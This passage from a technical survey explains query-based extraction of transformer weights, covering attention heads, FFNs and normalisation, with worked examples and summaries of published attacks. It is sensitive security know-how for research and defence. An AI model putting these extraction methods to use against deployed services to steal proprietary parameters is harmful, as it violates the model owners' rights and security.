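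The attacker again sends two tokens, a·e_j + b·e_i followed by a·e_j, and changes a and b together so that their product s stays the same. The score difference is then always sW_ij, and the head returns

a·v_j + (s/a)·v_i·sigmoid(sW_ij)

The attacker chooses the sign of s so that the two terms have opposite signs. As a increases, the first term strengthens and the second weakens, so the answer flips exactly once. The attacker uses binary search to find the flip, where the two terms cancel, and then solves for W_ij.

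For W₁₁ in the example, with s = −0.25, the answer changes from no to yes at a ≈ 0.34234. Both tokens involve only v₁, which cancels, and the sigmoid must equal 4a² = 0.4688. Inverting the sigmoid gives −0.125, and dividing by s gives W₁₁ = 0.5.

Finding all the flips takes on the order of d² log(d/(εμ)) queries if B is treated as a constant. Estimating v takes most of the queries in the proof. The attacker sends random one-token queries, multiplies each vector by +1 or −1 according to the answer, and averages the results. The average converges to the direction of v, but slowly, and the proof requires a very accurate estimate. Every entry of v must also be at least μ in absolute value, so zeros are no longer allowed. In the best case, where the entries of v are all equally large, the bound for a head of width 64 with B = 2 and ε = 0.1 is about 4 × 10¹⁶ queries before constants and logarithms,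 compared with 4,160 for the exact version.

Many of these queries look avoidable. The search for W_ij uses only the ratio v_j/v_i and the sign of v_i. The answer to a one-token query with t in coordinate i and −1 in coordinate j changes at t = v_j/v_i, so a binary search over t should find these ratios with far fewer queries.

Kim and Kim later extended the low-rank and yes-or-no methods to several heads, under further conditions. With more than one head, the parameters are not always identifiable, and the answer is a sum of sigmoids that the attacker can't invert directly.

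### A head followed by a feed-forward network

In a transformer block, the attacker doesn't see the head's output, because it passes through the FFN first. Bhattamishra and colleagues consider the simplest such model,

T(X) = wᵀ ReLU(A·y(X))

where y(X) is the average of the tokens weighted by attention. The matrix A combines the head's value map with the first layer of the FFN, and w is the FFN's output layer.

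The attacker can remove the ReLU by asking about X and then about −X, in which every token has the opposite sign. Each score is a product of two tokens, so the two minus signs cancel and the attention weights stay the same. The weighted average changes sign. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every z,

T(X) − T(−X) = wᵀA·y(X)

This difference equals the output of a single head with value vector v = Aᵀw. The attacker can therefore run the original attack on these differences, using two queries for each.

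Suppose that the head from the example feeds an FFN with two neurons:

T = ReLU(y₁ + y₂) − ReLU(−y₂)

Here Aᵀw = (1, 2), the same v as before. For the tokens (1, 1) and (1, 0), the weighted average is (1, 0.5744) and the model returns 1.5744. For the negated tokens it returns −0.5744. The difference, computed from the unrounded outputs, is 2.1489. This is exactly what the head returned without an FFN, even though a different neuron was active in each query.

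When a query contains only one token, the attention-weighted average is the token itself, so T(x) = wᵀ ReLU(Ax) and the attacker can query the FFN with any input. The attacker can therefore start with either the attention or the FFN in this one-layer model, but would have to recover the attention first in a deep network.

To recover the FFN, Bhattamishra and colleagues assume that the attacker has a separate algorithm that learns ReLU networks from value queries, but existing algorithms don't fit well. One, by Milli and others, requires the neurons' weight vectors to be linearly independent, which is impossible if there are more neurons than inputs, as there usually are in a transformer. Another, by Daniely and Granot, has milder requirements but doesn't directly apply to networks without biases, though Bhattamishra and colleagues conjecture that it could be adapted. Kim and Kim later removed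 the need for a separate learner under their own set of conditions.

The subtraction also fails if Aᵀw is zero. For example, the FFN ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(−y₁) equals |y₁|, so T(X) and T(−X) are always the same. Their difference then gives no information about W, although the answers themselves still depend on it.

Unlike this model, a standard transformer block has normalisation, a residual path around each part and, often, biases in the FFN. Biases break the identity, because ReLU(z + c) − ReLU(−z + c) isn't linear in z unless c is zero. Normalisation preserves the change of sign only if it adds no learned offset.

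The residual path is probably the least serious of these. It adds terms that also change sign with X, so the difference gains only a linear function of the last token. An attacker could separate this function from v by setting the last token to zero, which makes all scores zero and all attention weights equal. But Bhattamishra and colleagues leave the residual path out of their model and don't prove a result that includes it.

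Their theorem covers only ReLU, but the subtraction would also work with GELU or SiLU, because both satisfy σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, the identity that Shi and Fu used on gated FFNs. An attacker could therefore recover the attention head in front of an ordinary smooth FFN without biases the same way, and would need a different method only for the FFN itself.

With a gated FFN, the sum simplifies instead of the difference. The sum is quadratic in the attention output, so the attacker can't treat it as a single head's output.

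## Several attention heads, August 2026

Transformers run several attention heads side by side and add up their outputs. The attack on a single head works because the response to a two-token query contains only one unknown score, which the attacker finds by inverting the sigmoid. With H heads, the attacker sees only the sum of H terms, each with its own unknown score.

For some models, two-token queries reveal nothing about the score matrices. Suppose two heads have the same value vector v but opposite score matrices, W and −W. For the tokens x and q, one head gives x the weight sigmoid(s) and the other gives it sigmoid(−s), where s = (x − q)ᵀWq. These weights add up to 1, so the heads' outputs sum to (x + q)ᵀv whatever W is.

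With a third token, the answer depends on W. If the attacker sends x followed by two copies of q, the weights on x are eˢ/(eˢ + 2) and e⁻ˢ/(e⁻ˢ + 2), which add up to 0.667 when s is 0 and to 0.7 when s is ln 2.

### Heads that no query can tell apart

Longer inputs don't help recover the individual value vectors of heads that share a score matrix. Bhattamishra and colleagues give a counterexample in which every head has the same score matrix A and head h has the value vector λ_h b, where the λ_h are nonnegative and add up to 1. All the heads then assign the same attention weights, and their outputs add up to that of a single head with value vector b. With b = (1, 2), a model whose two heads have value vectors (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1) gives the same answer to every query as one whose heads have (0.9, 1.8) and (0.1, 0.2).

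Bhattamishra and colleagues concluded that exact recovery needs further assumptions. They proved that the heads are identifiable, up to their order, if the parameters of different heads lie in mutually orthogonal subspaces. An attacker who also knows a basis for each subspace can recover the heads one at a time. But ordinary training doesn't force heads into orthogonal subspaces, and an attacker has no obvious way to learn the bases.

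Kim and Kim drop this assumption and aim for something that queries can determine, which they call the canonical representation. To obtain it, merge all heads that have the same score matrix, add up their value vectors, and discard any merged head whose sum is zero. Suppose a model has four heads:

- Two have score matrix A, with value vectors (1, 2) and (3, −1).
- Two have score matrix B, with value vectors (2, 2) and (−2, −2).

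The canonical representation is a single head with score matrix A and value vector (4, 1). The heads with score matrix B cancel on every input, so no attacker could detect them.

Kim and Kim prove that two models have the same canonical representation exactly when they agree on all inputs of three tokens. The example with W and −W shows that two tokens aren't enough. Bhattamishra and colleagues had left open whether one can decide if two sets of parameters compute the same function. The theorem implies that, for models that return one number at the last token, comparing the two canonical representations is enough.

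In a trained model, two score matrices are unlikely to be exactly equal, so the canonical representation would normally contain every head. Nearly equal matrices cause a different problem when the answers contain errors.

### Separating the heads by repeating a token

To separate the heads, the attacker picks two vectors, u and q, and sends the token q + u followed by m copies of q. In head h, the score of the altered token exceeds the score of each copy by uᵀW_h q. Write

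r_h = exp(uᵀW_h q)

c_h = uᵀv_h

The altered token gets the weight r_h/(m + r_h), and its value exceeds that of q by c_h. The attacker also sends q alone and subtracts that answer, which leaves

R(m) = Σ_h c_h r_h / (m + r_h)

As m increases, the copies take attention weight away from the altered token, but more slowly in heads that give it a high score. Each head therefore contributes a curve of a different shape, and the attacker can work out the individual curves from their sum.

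Suppose two heads have r = 2 and r = 3, and both have c = 1. The attacker sees only the last column of this table.

| Copies of q | Head with r = 2 | Head with r = 3 | R(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 17/12 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 3/7 | 16/21 |

With two heads, R must be a fraction of the form (a₁z + a₀)/(z² + b₁z + b₀). Multiplying by the denominator turns each of the four answers into a linear equation:

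a₁m + a₀ = R(m)·(m² + b₁m + b₀)

The solution is a₁ = 5, a₀ = 12, b₁ = 5 and b₀ = 6, so

R(z) = (5z + 12) / (z² + 5z + 6) = 2/(z + 2) + 3/(z + 3)

R has one pole for each head, at z = −2 and z = −3, where its denominator is zero. A prompt can't contain a negative number of copies of a token, but the attacker now has a formula for R and can find the poles by factoring the denominator. The poles give r = 2 and r = 3, whose logarithms are the scores, 0.69 and 1.10. Dividing each numerator by its r gives c = 1 for both heads.

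Four answers are enough because no other fraction of this form fits them. If two such fractions agreed at four points, cross-multiplying and subtracting would give a polynomial of degree at most three with four zeros. A nonzero polynomial of that degree has at most three zeros, so the fractions would be the same. By the same argument, 2H answers are enough for H heads.

The method fails for a particular u and q if two heads have the same r, because their poles coincide, or if some head's c is zero, because its pole disappears. Random choices of u and q avoid both problems with probability one, since canonical heads have different score matrices and nonzero value vectors.

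Each pole belongs to one attention head and reveals something about that head alone, just as each kink in a ReLU network does for one neuron. As with a single head, the attacker doesn't have to search for the poles and can choose every query in advance.

### Matching the heads across probes

Each choice of u and q gives a pair of numbers for every head, but the pairs come in no particular order. To recover a whole matrix, the attacker needs many choices of u and q and has to know which pairs belong to the same head. The attacker can't always tell from the c values, because different heads may have the same value vector.

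One additional interpolation, using the sum of two directions, shows which r values belong to the same head. Since the score uᵀW_h q is linear in u, each head's score for u₁ + u₂ is the sum of its scores for u₁ and u₂, so its r values multiply. Suppose u₁ gives r values of 2 and 3, as above, and u₂ gives 4 and 5 with the same q. Querying u₁ + u₂ will give 8 and 15 if the head with 2 is also the head with 4, or 10 and 12 if it is the head with 5.

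Suppose the result is 10 and 12, with u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (0, 1) and q = (1, 0). Suppose also that for u₂, c was −1 for the head with r = 5 and 3 for the head with r = 4. One head then has the value vector (1, −1), and the first column of its score matrix is (ln 2, ln 5). The other has the value vector (1, 3) and the first column (ln 3, ln 4). To get the remaining columns, the attacker changes q and matches the heads in the same way, using sums of two q vectors.

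In general, Kim and Kim use d random directions for u and d for q. All pairs together require d² interpolations, and matching takes another d − 1 for sums of u vectors and d(d − 1) for sums of q vectors. That makes 2d² − 1 interpolations with 2H queries each. The attacker also has to subtract one-token answers, but needs to ask for only one of them. Every head gives a single token the weight 1, so once the attacker has the value vectors, they can calculate the other one-token answers. The total is

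2H(2d² − 1) + 1 = 4Hd² − 2H + 1

queries, none longer than 2H + 1 tokens. The example with two heads of width two would take 29 queries of at most five tokens to recover 12 parameters. For larger models the ratio approaches four queries per parameter.

For a single head, the formula gives 4d² − 1 queries, about four times as many as the single-head attack needs. This is because each interpolation takes two answers instead of one, and matching, which a single head doesn't need, roughly doubles the number of interpolations.

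An attacker who doesn't know the number of canonical heads can use any upper bound H₀ in place of H. They collect 2H₀ answers for each interpolation and find the smallest number of poles that fits, which is the number of heads. Kim and Kim also extend the low-rank method to several heads. If each score matrix has rank at most r, the method needs on the order of Hrd queries, with the same unspecified constant as for one head.

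### What happens when the answers are not exact

The query count assumes exact answers and exact arithmetic. Kim and Kim prove that if each answer is off by at most τ, and τ is small enough, the error in the recovered parameters is at most C·τ. Both C and how small τ must be depend on the target's weights and the random directions, so an attacker can't calculate them beforehand.

C becomes large when heads are nearly equal. If the r values in the example were 2 and 2.001 instead of 2 and 3, a single head with r = 2.0005 and c = 2 would give the same four answers to within 2 × 10⁻⁸. An attacker whose answers are accurate to only six decimal places couldn't tell whether there is one head or two.

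More heads make this worse. Kim and Kim's bound for the error in the poles contains the factor (2/g)ᴴ⁻¹, where H is the number of heads and g is the smallest gap between two r values. With a gap of 0.1, the factor is 20 for two heads and 1.3 billion for eight. The bound is conservative, so actual errors can be much smaller.

No other method could avoid the problem completely. Kim and Kim construct models of width one in which two heads have nearly the same score parameter and opposite value parameters. For example, the score parameters could be 0 and 0.000001, with value parameters 1 and −1. If every token lies between −1 and 1, the heads almost cancel and the output stays within a millionth of zero. The same is true with score parameters of 1 and 1.000001. An oracle that is allowed errors of up to a millionth could therefore answer every such query with zero for either model. Whatever parameters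 the attacker returns, they will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two. Larger tokens make the difference easier to detect, but for any deterministic attacker with a limited number of queries, the gap between the heads can be made so small that larger tokens don't help either.

This rules out a guarantee for every model, but it would matter little to someone who only wants a working copy, because a copy that left out both heads would produce nearly the same outputs on inputs of that size.

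Kim and Kim tested the attack on attention models with random weights, 100 for each combination of width and number of heads. The attack recovered every head of all 800 models, with errors below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, when answers and calculations had 180 decimal digits. The largest models had width 128, eight heads and 132,096 parameters, and the attack needed 524,273 queries for each.

They then rounded the oracle's answers to ordinary 64-bit numbers and kept everything else at 180 digits. They counted a run as successful if it returned all the heads with an error below 0.01. In a second version, the attacker asked for all the one-token answers directly, so that errors in the recovered value vectors couldn't spread to later steps.

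| Width | Heads | Successes, 180-digit answers | Successes, 64-bit answers | Successes, 64-bit, all one-token answers queried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 100 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 31 of 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 8 | 4 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Another experiment, which added errors of known size to the answers, explains the failures. The errors typically grew by a factor of about 7 million for two heads of width three, and about 10¹⁵ for four heads of width four. A 64-bit number near 1 has a rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶, so a growth factor of 10¹⁵ leaves an error of about 0.1 in the parameters.

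These models are tiny, and the attack already fails on most of them at a precision that few services would exceed. But some of the failures may be avoidable, because Kim and Kim used the same probe scale in every experiment, and the scale affects how far apart the poles are. Very short probes push all the r values towards 1, while very long ones spread them over so many orders of magnitude that other numerical errors grow. The results don't show how well an attacker could do by adjusting the scale to the target.

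### A second attack in the same month

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models*, also recover a canonical version of the model in polynomial time. They report extracting a six-head model with token dimension 8 end to end in finite precision, to an accuracy of 2⁻⁵¹ (about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶).

The comparison with Kim and Kim's experiments depends on the oracle's precision. An error of 2⁻⁵¹ is close to the resolution of 64-bit numbers. If the oracle returned 64-bit answers, the errors hardly grew, and the attack is far more robust than Kim and Kim's, which failed on all 100 models of width 8 with only four heads. If the oracle returned many more digits, the result is closer to Kim and Kim's successes with 180 digits.

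On 13 August 2026, Wang and colleagues submitted a paper describing what they call the first attack on multi-head attention models. Kim and Kim don't cite it or claim to be first in their paper from the same month, so the two groups probably worked independently. Bhattamishra and colleagues had already described how to recover several heads if they lie in known orthogonal subspaces, but neither August attack needs that assumption.

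### When the oracle only says yes or no

Kim and Kim also consider an attacker who learns only whether the output is positive. For some models, recovery is then impossible. Take two heads of width one with value parameters 1 and −1 and score parameters a and b, where a is smaller than b. If the tokens aren't all equal and the last token is nonzero, the output always has the opposite sign to the last token. This is true for any such a and b, so an attacker can't tell whether they are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, however many queries they make.

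In this example the value vectors add up to zero. If they don't, the attacker can use one-token queries to estimate the direction of their sum, and then recover R(m) from yes-or-no answers by rescaling. They replace q by q/a and u by a·u, for a positive number a. This leaves every score difference unchanged, and the output becomes

B/a + a·R(m)

where B is the model's answer to q alone. If B is positive and R(m) is negative, the output changes sign at exactly one value of a, which the attacker finds by repeated halving. At that point R(m) = −B/a². As with a single head, the common scale of the value vectors remains unknown.

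The theorem also requires the attacker to know in advance how strongly errors can grow for this target. This condition would be hard to meet in practice, and Kim and Kim don't claim that an attacker could learn the growth from yes-or-no answers.

### A feed-forward network after the heads

Subtracting the output for −X from the output for X still works when several heads feed a ReLU network without biases. The difference is the output of a multi-head attention model, so Kim and Kim can recover every W_h and v_h with twice as many queries as before. But this isn't enough to rebuild the feed-forward network.

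The missing information can be written as a table with one row per head and one column per neuron. Each entry is a vector describing how the head influences the neuron, multiplied by the neuron's outgoing weight. The vector v_h is the total of row h. One-token queries give the column totals up to sign, because every head then passes the same token to the neurons. But row and column totals don't determine a table. For example, the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has the same totals as the one with rows (2, 1) and (2, 5).

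The attacker finds the column totals by sending single tokens and measuring how the slope changes at each kink, as in the ReLU attacks. They find the individual entries by sending the token Tq + u/T followed by copies of Tq, for a large number T. The two factors of T cancel in the score differences, so the attention weights don't depend on T. But the large vector Tq dominates the input to each neuron and fixes that input's sign.

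As long as no neuron changes sign, the sum of the answers to X and −X is linear in the unknown entries. The attacker separates the heads by varying the number of copies, as before, and then separates the neurons by choosing vectors q that give different combinations of positive and negative neurons. The attacker doesn't know how large T has to be, so they increase it until two successive reconstructions are identical.

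The extracted model is functionally equivalent to the original and has up to 2m + 2 neurons, where m is the original number. Kim and Kim build each neuron from an absolute value and a linear part, without determining which side of its kink it is active on. The method works even if there are more neurons than inputs, as is usual in a transformer, and it needs no separate algorithm for learning the feed-forward network.

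The attacker must know the number of neurons, every neuron must have a nonzero column total, and no two of these totals may be parallel. The combinations of neuron signs must also be distinguishable in a sense that the theorem specifies. The attack finishes after finitely many queries with probability one, but Kim and Kim give no limit on the number of queries that holds for all models. They didn't test this part in experiments. Its stopping rule requires two results to be exactly equal, so it would need changing for an oracle that rounds its answers.

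Biases in the feed-forward network break the subtraction, just as they do with a single head. Wang and colleagues report extracting one-layer transformers with biases in the ReLU network, and support this with finite-precision experiments. The limitation they describe concerns single-head models.

Biases need not prevent the attack, because they can cancel. Take one neuron, ReLU(y + 1), where y is the output of the attention head. If y is 5, the answers to X and −X are 6 and 0, a difference of 6. If y is 5.2, they are 6.2 and 0, a difference of 6.2. The bias adds 1 to both differences, so subtracting one from the other leaves 0.2, the change in y. The biases of more neurons also cancel, provided that every neuron's input is further from zero than its bias and keeps its sign from one query to the next. Tokens of the form Tq + u/T and Tq could in principle meet these conditions without changing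 the attention scores. But the effect of u on the output shrinks as T grows, so the attacker would need more precise answers.

### Learning from random examples

An attacker who can't choose the inputs faces a much harder problem. In *Provably Learning a Multi-Head Attention Layer*, Chen and Li (2025) study a learner who receives random inputs, with every coordinate either +1 or −1, and the layer's full output for every token. By Kim and Kim's summary, the algorithm's running time is (dN) raised to a power on the order of H³, where N is the number of tokens, so doubling the number of heads multiplies the exponent by eight. In Kim and Kim's attack, doubling the number of heads only doubles the number of queries, and the calculations that follow take on the order of d²H³ + d³H steps, not counting the factoring of the polynomials.

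The two results can't be compared directly, because Chen and Li's learner sees more of the output and only has to predict it approximately, while Kim and Kim recover parameters and assume exact answers. Still, Kim and Kim's attack shows how much choosing the inputs helps. It depends on sequences in which all tokens but one are identical, and on queries that differ only in the number of copies. In a random sample of sign vectors with 64 coordinates, the chance that a second token equals the first is 1 in 2⁶⁴. Without repeated tokens, each example mixes the scores of many different tokens in every head, and the learner has no simple formula in m whose poles separate the heads.

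The softmax is part of the difficulty. Yau and colleagues found a polynomial-time method that uses random examples to learn multi-head linear attention, which has no softmax.

Additional heads still make extraction harder when the attacker can choose the queries. In Kim and Kim's attack, the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of heads, but the answers have to be accurate to many more digits. A service that returns 64-bit numbers can't provide that precision, no matter how many queries the attacker makes.

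## What layer normalisation does to extraction

The attacks on attention heads and smooth FFNs mostly avoid normalisation. Bhattamishra and colleagues study models without it, as do Kim and Kim, while Hasan and Vassilev insert their queries after it. A limited search found no paper from 2026 that recovers weights by querying through LayerNorm or RMSNorm. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) recovers transformer weights, with most errors between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², but it uses a different kind of access because it attacks private-inference systems that shuffle values to protect the model.

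Much of normalisation's effect on an attack can still be derived from its formula. Calculations below that cite no paper are derived this way and have no experimental support. The examples use RMSNorm with gain γ = 1 and, unless stated otherwise, with the small constant ε set to zero. LayerNorm is unsuitable for two-coordinate examples because it maps every input with unequal entries to (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

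### What happens to slopes

Write s for the number that the normalisation divides by and x̂ for the normalised vector before the gain. For LayerNorm, x̂ = Px/s, where the matrix P subtracts the mean. The slopes of the output form the matrix

J = diag(γ)·(P − x̂x̂ᵀ/d) / s

For RMSNorm, the identity matrix replaces P. At (3, 4), for example, s is 3.54, x̂ is (0.85, 1.13) and

J = [0.18, −0.14; −0.14, 0.10]

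Multiplying J by (3, 4) gives zero, because lengthening the input doesn't change the output. A small step at right angles to the input changes the output by that step divided by s. LayerNorm also removes a second direction, since adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change its output.

An attacker measuring slopes through RMSNorm therefore learns nothing about one direction at each input. This direction changes with the input, so the attacker can get the missing information from slopes measured at other inputs.

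### Kinks on a cone

Without normalisation, a ReLU neuron with weights (1, 0) and bias −0.5 switches between inactive and active at the line x₁ = 0.5. With RMSNorm in front, it switches where x₁/s = 0.5, where s is the root mean square of the inputs. These points form two rays from the origin, at about 69 degrees on either side of the positive x₁ axis. With more inputs, the rays become a cone.

The points (0.5, 1.32) and (0.5, −1.32) lie on the two rays, and s is 1 at both. If the outgoing weight is 1, the slope jumps by (0.875, −0.331) at the first point and by (0.875, 0.331) at the second. The original ReLU attack would output two different neurons, with weights in the ratios 1 to −0.38 and 1 to 0.38.

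The two jumps still contain the right answer. Each equals the weight vector w without its component along x̂. Since w·x̂ = −b at every kink, the jump is

w + (b/d)·x̂

Subtracting the second jump from the first cancels w and leaves (0, −0.661), which is b/2 times (0, 2.646). So b is −0.5, and substituting it into either jump gives w = (1, 0). With more than two inputs, the same subtraction tests whether two kinks belong to one neuron. If they do, the difference between their jumps must be parallel to the difference between their normalised inputs. The attacker has to try both relative signs for the jumps, and the outgoing weight still multiplies everything, as it does without normalisation.

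The function curves between kinks, so subtracting the slopes on either side of a kink no longer cancels the other neurons exactly. But within each region the function is still exactly linear in x̂, and the attacker can compute x̂ for every input they send, so they can write each answer from one region as a linear function of x̂ and solve for the coefficients.

Normalising an input that the attacker chooses thus restricts their probes to a sphere but doesn't hide the next layer. The gain γ and LayerNorm's offset β disappear into that layer, since

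W₁(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b₁ = (W₁ diag(γ))·x̂ + (W₁β + b₁)

An attacker recovers the two brackets but can't separate the terms inside them, and a working copy doesn't need them separated. After LayerNorm, the attacker also can't determine the component of each row of W₁ diag(γ) along the all-ones vector. That component never affects the output because the entries of x̂ sum to zero.

### How far the probes can reach

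The normalised vector always has length √d, so |w·x̂| can't exceed √d times the length of w. A ReLU neuron whose bias is larger than this bound in absolute value never switches.

This limit matters more for the attacks on smooth activations that rely on very long inputs. Suppose a layer has 128 neurons with weight vectors of length 1 and no biases. Without RMSNorm, a random input vector 100 times the usual length would give only about three neurons an input between −3 and 3, where GELU bends. RMSNorm rescales the vector to its usual length, so about 99.7% of the neurons' inputs fall within that range however long the vector was.

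Attacks that compare near-linear zones may therefore fail behind a normalisation, at least in wide layers with weights of this size. The step in the attack on gated FFNs that measures outputs at very large inputs may fail for the same reason. The limit helps the curvature attack, which needs neurons to be in their bent zones.

An attacker can get inside the sphere by exploiting ε. When the input is tiny, ε dominates the denominator and the output is shorter than √d. To produce a chosen normalised vector z, shorter than √d, the attacker sends

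x = √ε · z / √(1 − ‖z‖²/d)

For example, with ε = 10⁻⁵ and d = 2, sending (0.00101, 0.00135) produces z = (0.3, 0.4). An attacker who knows ε can therefore query the next layer at any point inside the sphere, almost as if the normalisation weren't there. ReLU kinks become flat again in terms of z, and Hasan and Vassilev's method could in principle work on inputs sent through RMSNorm. LayerNorm allows the same, but only for vectors whose entries add up to zero. The attacker still can't give the next layer very large inputs, and must be able to send real-valued vectors about a thousandth of the usual size.

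### Curvature from the normalisation itself

An attacker who stays on the sphere and measures second derivatives has another problem. Hasan and Vassilev write down what they would see in front of LayerNorm. If q is the function that follows the normalisation and z = LN(x), the Hessian with respect to x is

Jᵀ·(Hessian of q)·J + Σ_r (∂q/∂z_r)·(Hessian of LN_r)

where LN_r is the r-th output of LayerNorm. The first term is the FFN's curvature as seen through J. The second comes from the normalisation and would be there even if q were linear. An attacker in front of LayerNorm would have to separate the two.

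For RMSNorm the second term turns out to be simple. Along directions at right angles to x, it equals the identity matrix multiplied by

−(g·x̂) / (d·s²)

where g is the slope of q. Suppose the layer after RMSNorm just returns the first coordinate. At (3, 4), the output then has a second derivative of −0.034 along the direction (4, −3), although the layer is linear and has no neurons at all.

Each Hessian therefore contains one unknown multiple of a known matrix. In an attack like Hasan and Vassilev's, with 16 Hessians and 128 neurons, this adds 16 unknowns to the existing 10,000 or so. The attacker also loses the component of every neuron's weights along x̂, so a single base point is no longer enough. Neither change seems to rule out the attack, but the original method recovered the directions only approximately, and nobody knows how much worse it would do with these changes.

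### A single attention head behind RMSNorm

The single-head attack of Bhattamishra and colleagues puts the token u + e_j in front of e_j. Some of these probes fail when RMSNorm is applied to the tokens first. For instance, (2, 0) and (1, 0) normalise to the same vector, so putting one in front of the other gives no information about W.

The idea behind the attack still works with other tokens. If the normalised tokens are z₁ and z₂, the score difference is (z₁ − z₂)ᵀWz₂, and the attacker can compute both vectors. The next example puts RMSNorm in front of the same head as before, with v = (1, 2) and the columns of W equal to (0.5, 0.3) and (−0.4, 1).

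| Tokens sent, last one on the right | Answer | Weight of the first token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.4142 | 1 | v₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2.8284 | 1 | v₂ = 2 |
| (−1, 0), (1, 0) | 1.0771 | 0.1192 | −4W₁₁ = −2, so W₁₁ = 0.5 |
| (0, 1), (1, 0) | 1.9818 | 0.4013 | 2(W₂₁ − W₁₁) = −0.4, so W₂₁ = 0.3 |
| (0, −1), (0, 1) | 2.7267 | 0.0180 | −4W₂₂ = −4, so W₂₂ = 1 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2.7474 | 0.0573 | 2(W₁₂ − W₂₂) = −2.8, so W₁₂ = −0.4 |

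Six queries are again enough. In general, the count stays at d² + d, because a sphere has enough points to give d independent differences from any last token. If the normalisation includes a gain γ, the attacker recovers W and v with γ merged into them.

Short probes, which keep the attention weights from saturating, work less well on the sphere. Adding a multiple c of the identity to W changes the score difference by only −c‖z₁ − z₂‖²/2. For two tokens 0.1 apart, the size of this change is 0.005c, so short probes make this part of W hard to measure. Using ε to get inside the sphere would avoid this problem.

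Kim and Kim's multi-head attack separates the heads by varying the number of copies of a token. This still works after layer normalisation because identical tokens stay identical. Matching heads across probes is harder because it relies on adding probe vectors. If two steps from a point on the sphere each end on the sphere, taking both usually leads off it, though not if the steps are at right angles. The attack also adds pairs of last tokens, and choosing steps at right angles doesn't help there. Inside the sphere, both kinds of sum are possible again if the vectors are short enough.

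### Normalisation between unknown layers

So far the attacker has known x̂, but the second normalisation in a transformer block acts on the sum of the last token and the attention output, so it divides by a number that depends on the unknown attention weights.

A two-dimensional example shows what this changes. Suppose an unknown layer doubles the second coordinate, RMSNorm follows, and the output is the first coordinate of the result:

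f(x) = √2·x₁ / √(x₁² + 4x₂²)

The answer at (1, 1) is 0.632. If the layer tripled the second coordinate instead, the answer would be 0.447, even though the output uses only the first. Each output depends on all the weights that feed the normalisation, because all the coordinates are divided by the same denominator. So the attacker can't work out x̂ first and then solve for the next layer.

A normalisation after a ReLU layer interferes less with an attack on that layer than one before it. If the attacker controls the input to the ReLU layer directly, the layer's kinks stay flat, and the slope still jumps along each neuron's weight vector. The later normalisation only changes the size of the jump. But a transformer's FFN also has a normalisation before it, and attention before that.

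### Subtracting the answer for −X

For a head followed by a ReLU FFN without biases, the attacker could remove the ReLU by subtracting the answer for −X from the answer for X. A normalisation without an offset doesn't break this, but LayerNorm's offset β changes the score of token i to

(z_i + β)ᵀW(z_N + β)

where z_i is the normalised token before the offset. When every z changes sign, z_iᵀWz_N stays the same but z_iᵀWβ flips. To see the effect, add β = (0.5, 0) after RMSNorm in the example head and send (0, 1) followed by (1, 0). The first token then gets a weight of 0.368, but in the negated query it gets 0.436. The offset also reaches the FFN, where it breaks the subtraction in the same way as a bias.

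With no offsets or biases, the residual path causes a different problem. Let r be the last token plus the attention output, c the vector through which the attacker reads the block's output, and ℓ the vector W₁ᵀW₂ᵀc. Subtracting the two answers gives

2c·r + ℓ·Norm(r)

The ReLU has gone, but the division by the length of r remains. The single-head attack can't use this expression directly.

The residual path also gives a way around the problem, in theory. In a pre-norm block, attention acts on normalised tokens, so lengthening the last token doesn't affect the attention output. The longer the last token is, the less the attention output therefore changes the direction of r. Norm(r) then hardly depends on the other tokens, and neither does the FFN's output. The attacker can send two queries that have the same very long last token but different other tokens, and subtract the answers. The last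 token's contribution cancels, the FFN's almost cancels, and the difference between the two attention outputs remains.

A concrete check uses the head from the table with an identity value map, reads the output through c = (1, 2) and adds an FFN that returns ReLU(n₁ + n₂), where n = Norm(r). One query is (0, 1) followed by a multiple of (1, 0), and the other is that last token alone. The correct score difference is −0.4.

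| Length of the last token | Difference between the answers | Score difference the attacker infers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9206 | 0.623 |
| 100 | 0.5755 | −0.377 |
| 10,000 | 0.5676 | −0.3998 |

This calculation assumes that the attacker already knows v. An attacker who doesn't could vary the number of copies of the last token, as Kim and Kim do, to get the score and the value together. The FFN's contribution almost cancels regardless of its activation, so the approach would also work with GELU, gates and biases.

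The method needs very precise answers, because the useful difference is tiny compared with the long token's own contribution. A final normalisation shrinks the difference further, in proportion to the token's length. In a deeper pre-norm model, every block would read nearly the same normalised tokens, so the attacker would see the sum of all the heads in all the blocks. Separating more heads takes even more precision. The method also requires inputs that no embedding table contains.

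### What the final normalisation reveals

The last normalisation in a language model helps the attacker. It puts the final hidden vectors on a sphere, which the output projection U maps to an ellipsoid. Carlini and colleagues show how fitting this ellipsoid to the logits narrows the unknown matrix G down to a rotation.

Consider two tokens whose secret rows in U are (1, 1) and (2, −1), in a model of width two with RMSNorm. The hidden vectors (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1.41, 0) all have the required length of √2. They give the logit pairs (2, 1), (0, 3) and (1.41, 2.83). The attacker looks for an ellipse through these points with its centre at zero. That means solving three linear equations for three coefficients, and the solution is

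5a² − 2ab + 2b² = 18

where a and b are the two logits. Written as a matrix, the left side is [5, −1; −1, 2]. Inverting this matrix and multiplying by 18/2 gives [2, 1; 1, 5], whose entries are the inner products of the secret rows. The attacker now knows that the rows have lengths √2 and √5 and are 72 degrees apart. Rotating both rows together would leave the ellipse unchanged, so their orientation stays unknown.

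For a model of width d, this leaves about d²/2 unknown numbers instead of d². The remaining unknowns come from the rotational symmetry of the residual stream, so no further analysis of the logits can remove them. Carlini and colleagues prove that this also holds with a nonzero ε. With LayerNorm, the rotation must also keep the all-ones direction fixed.

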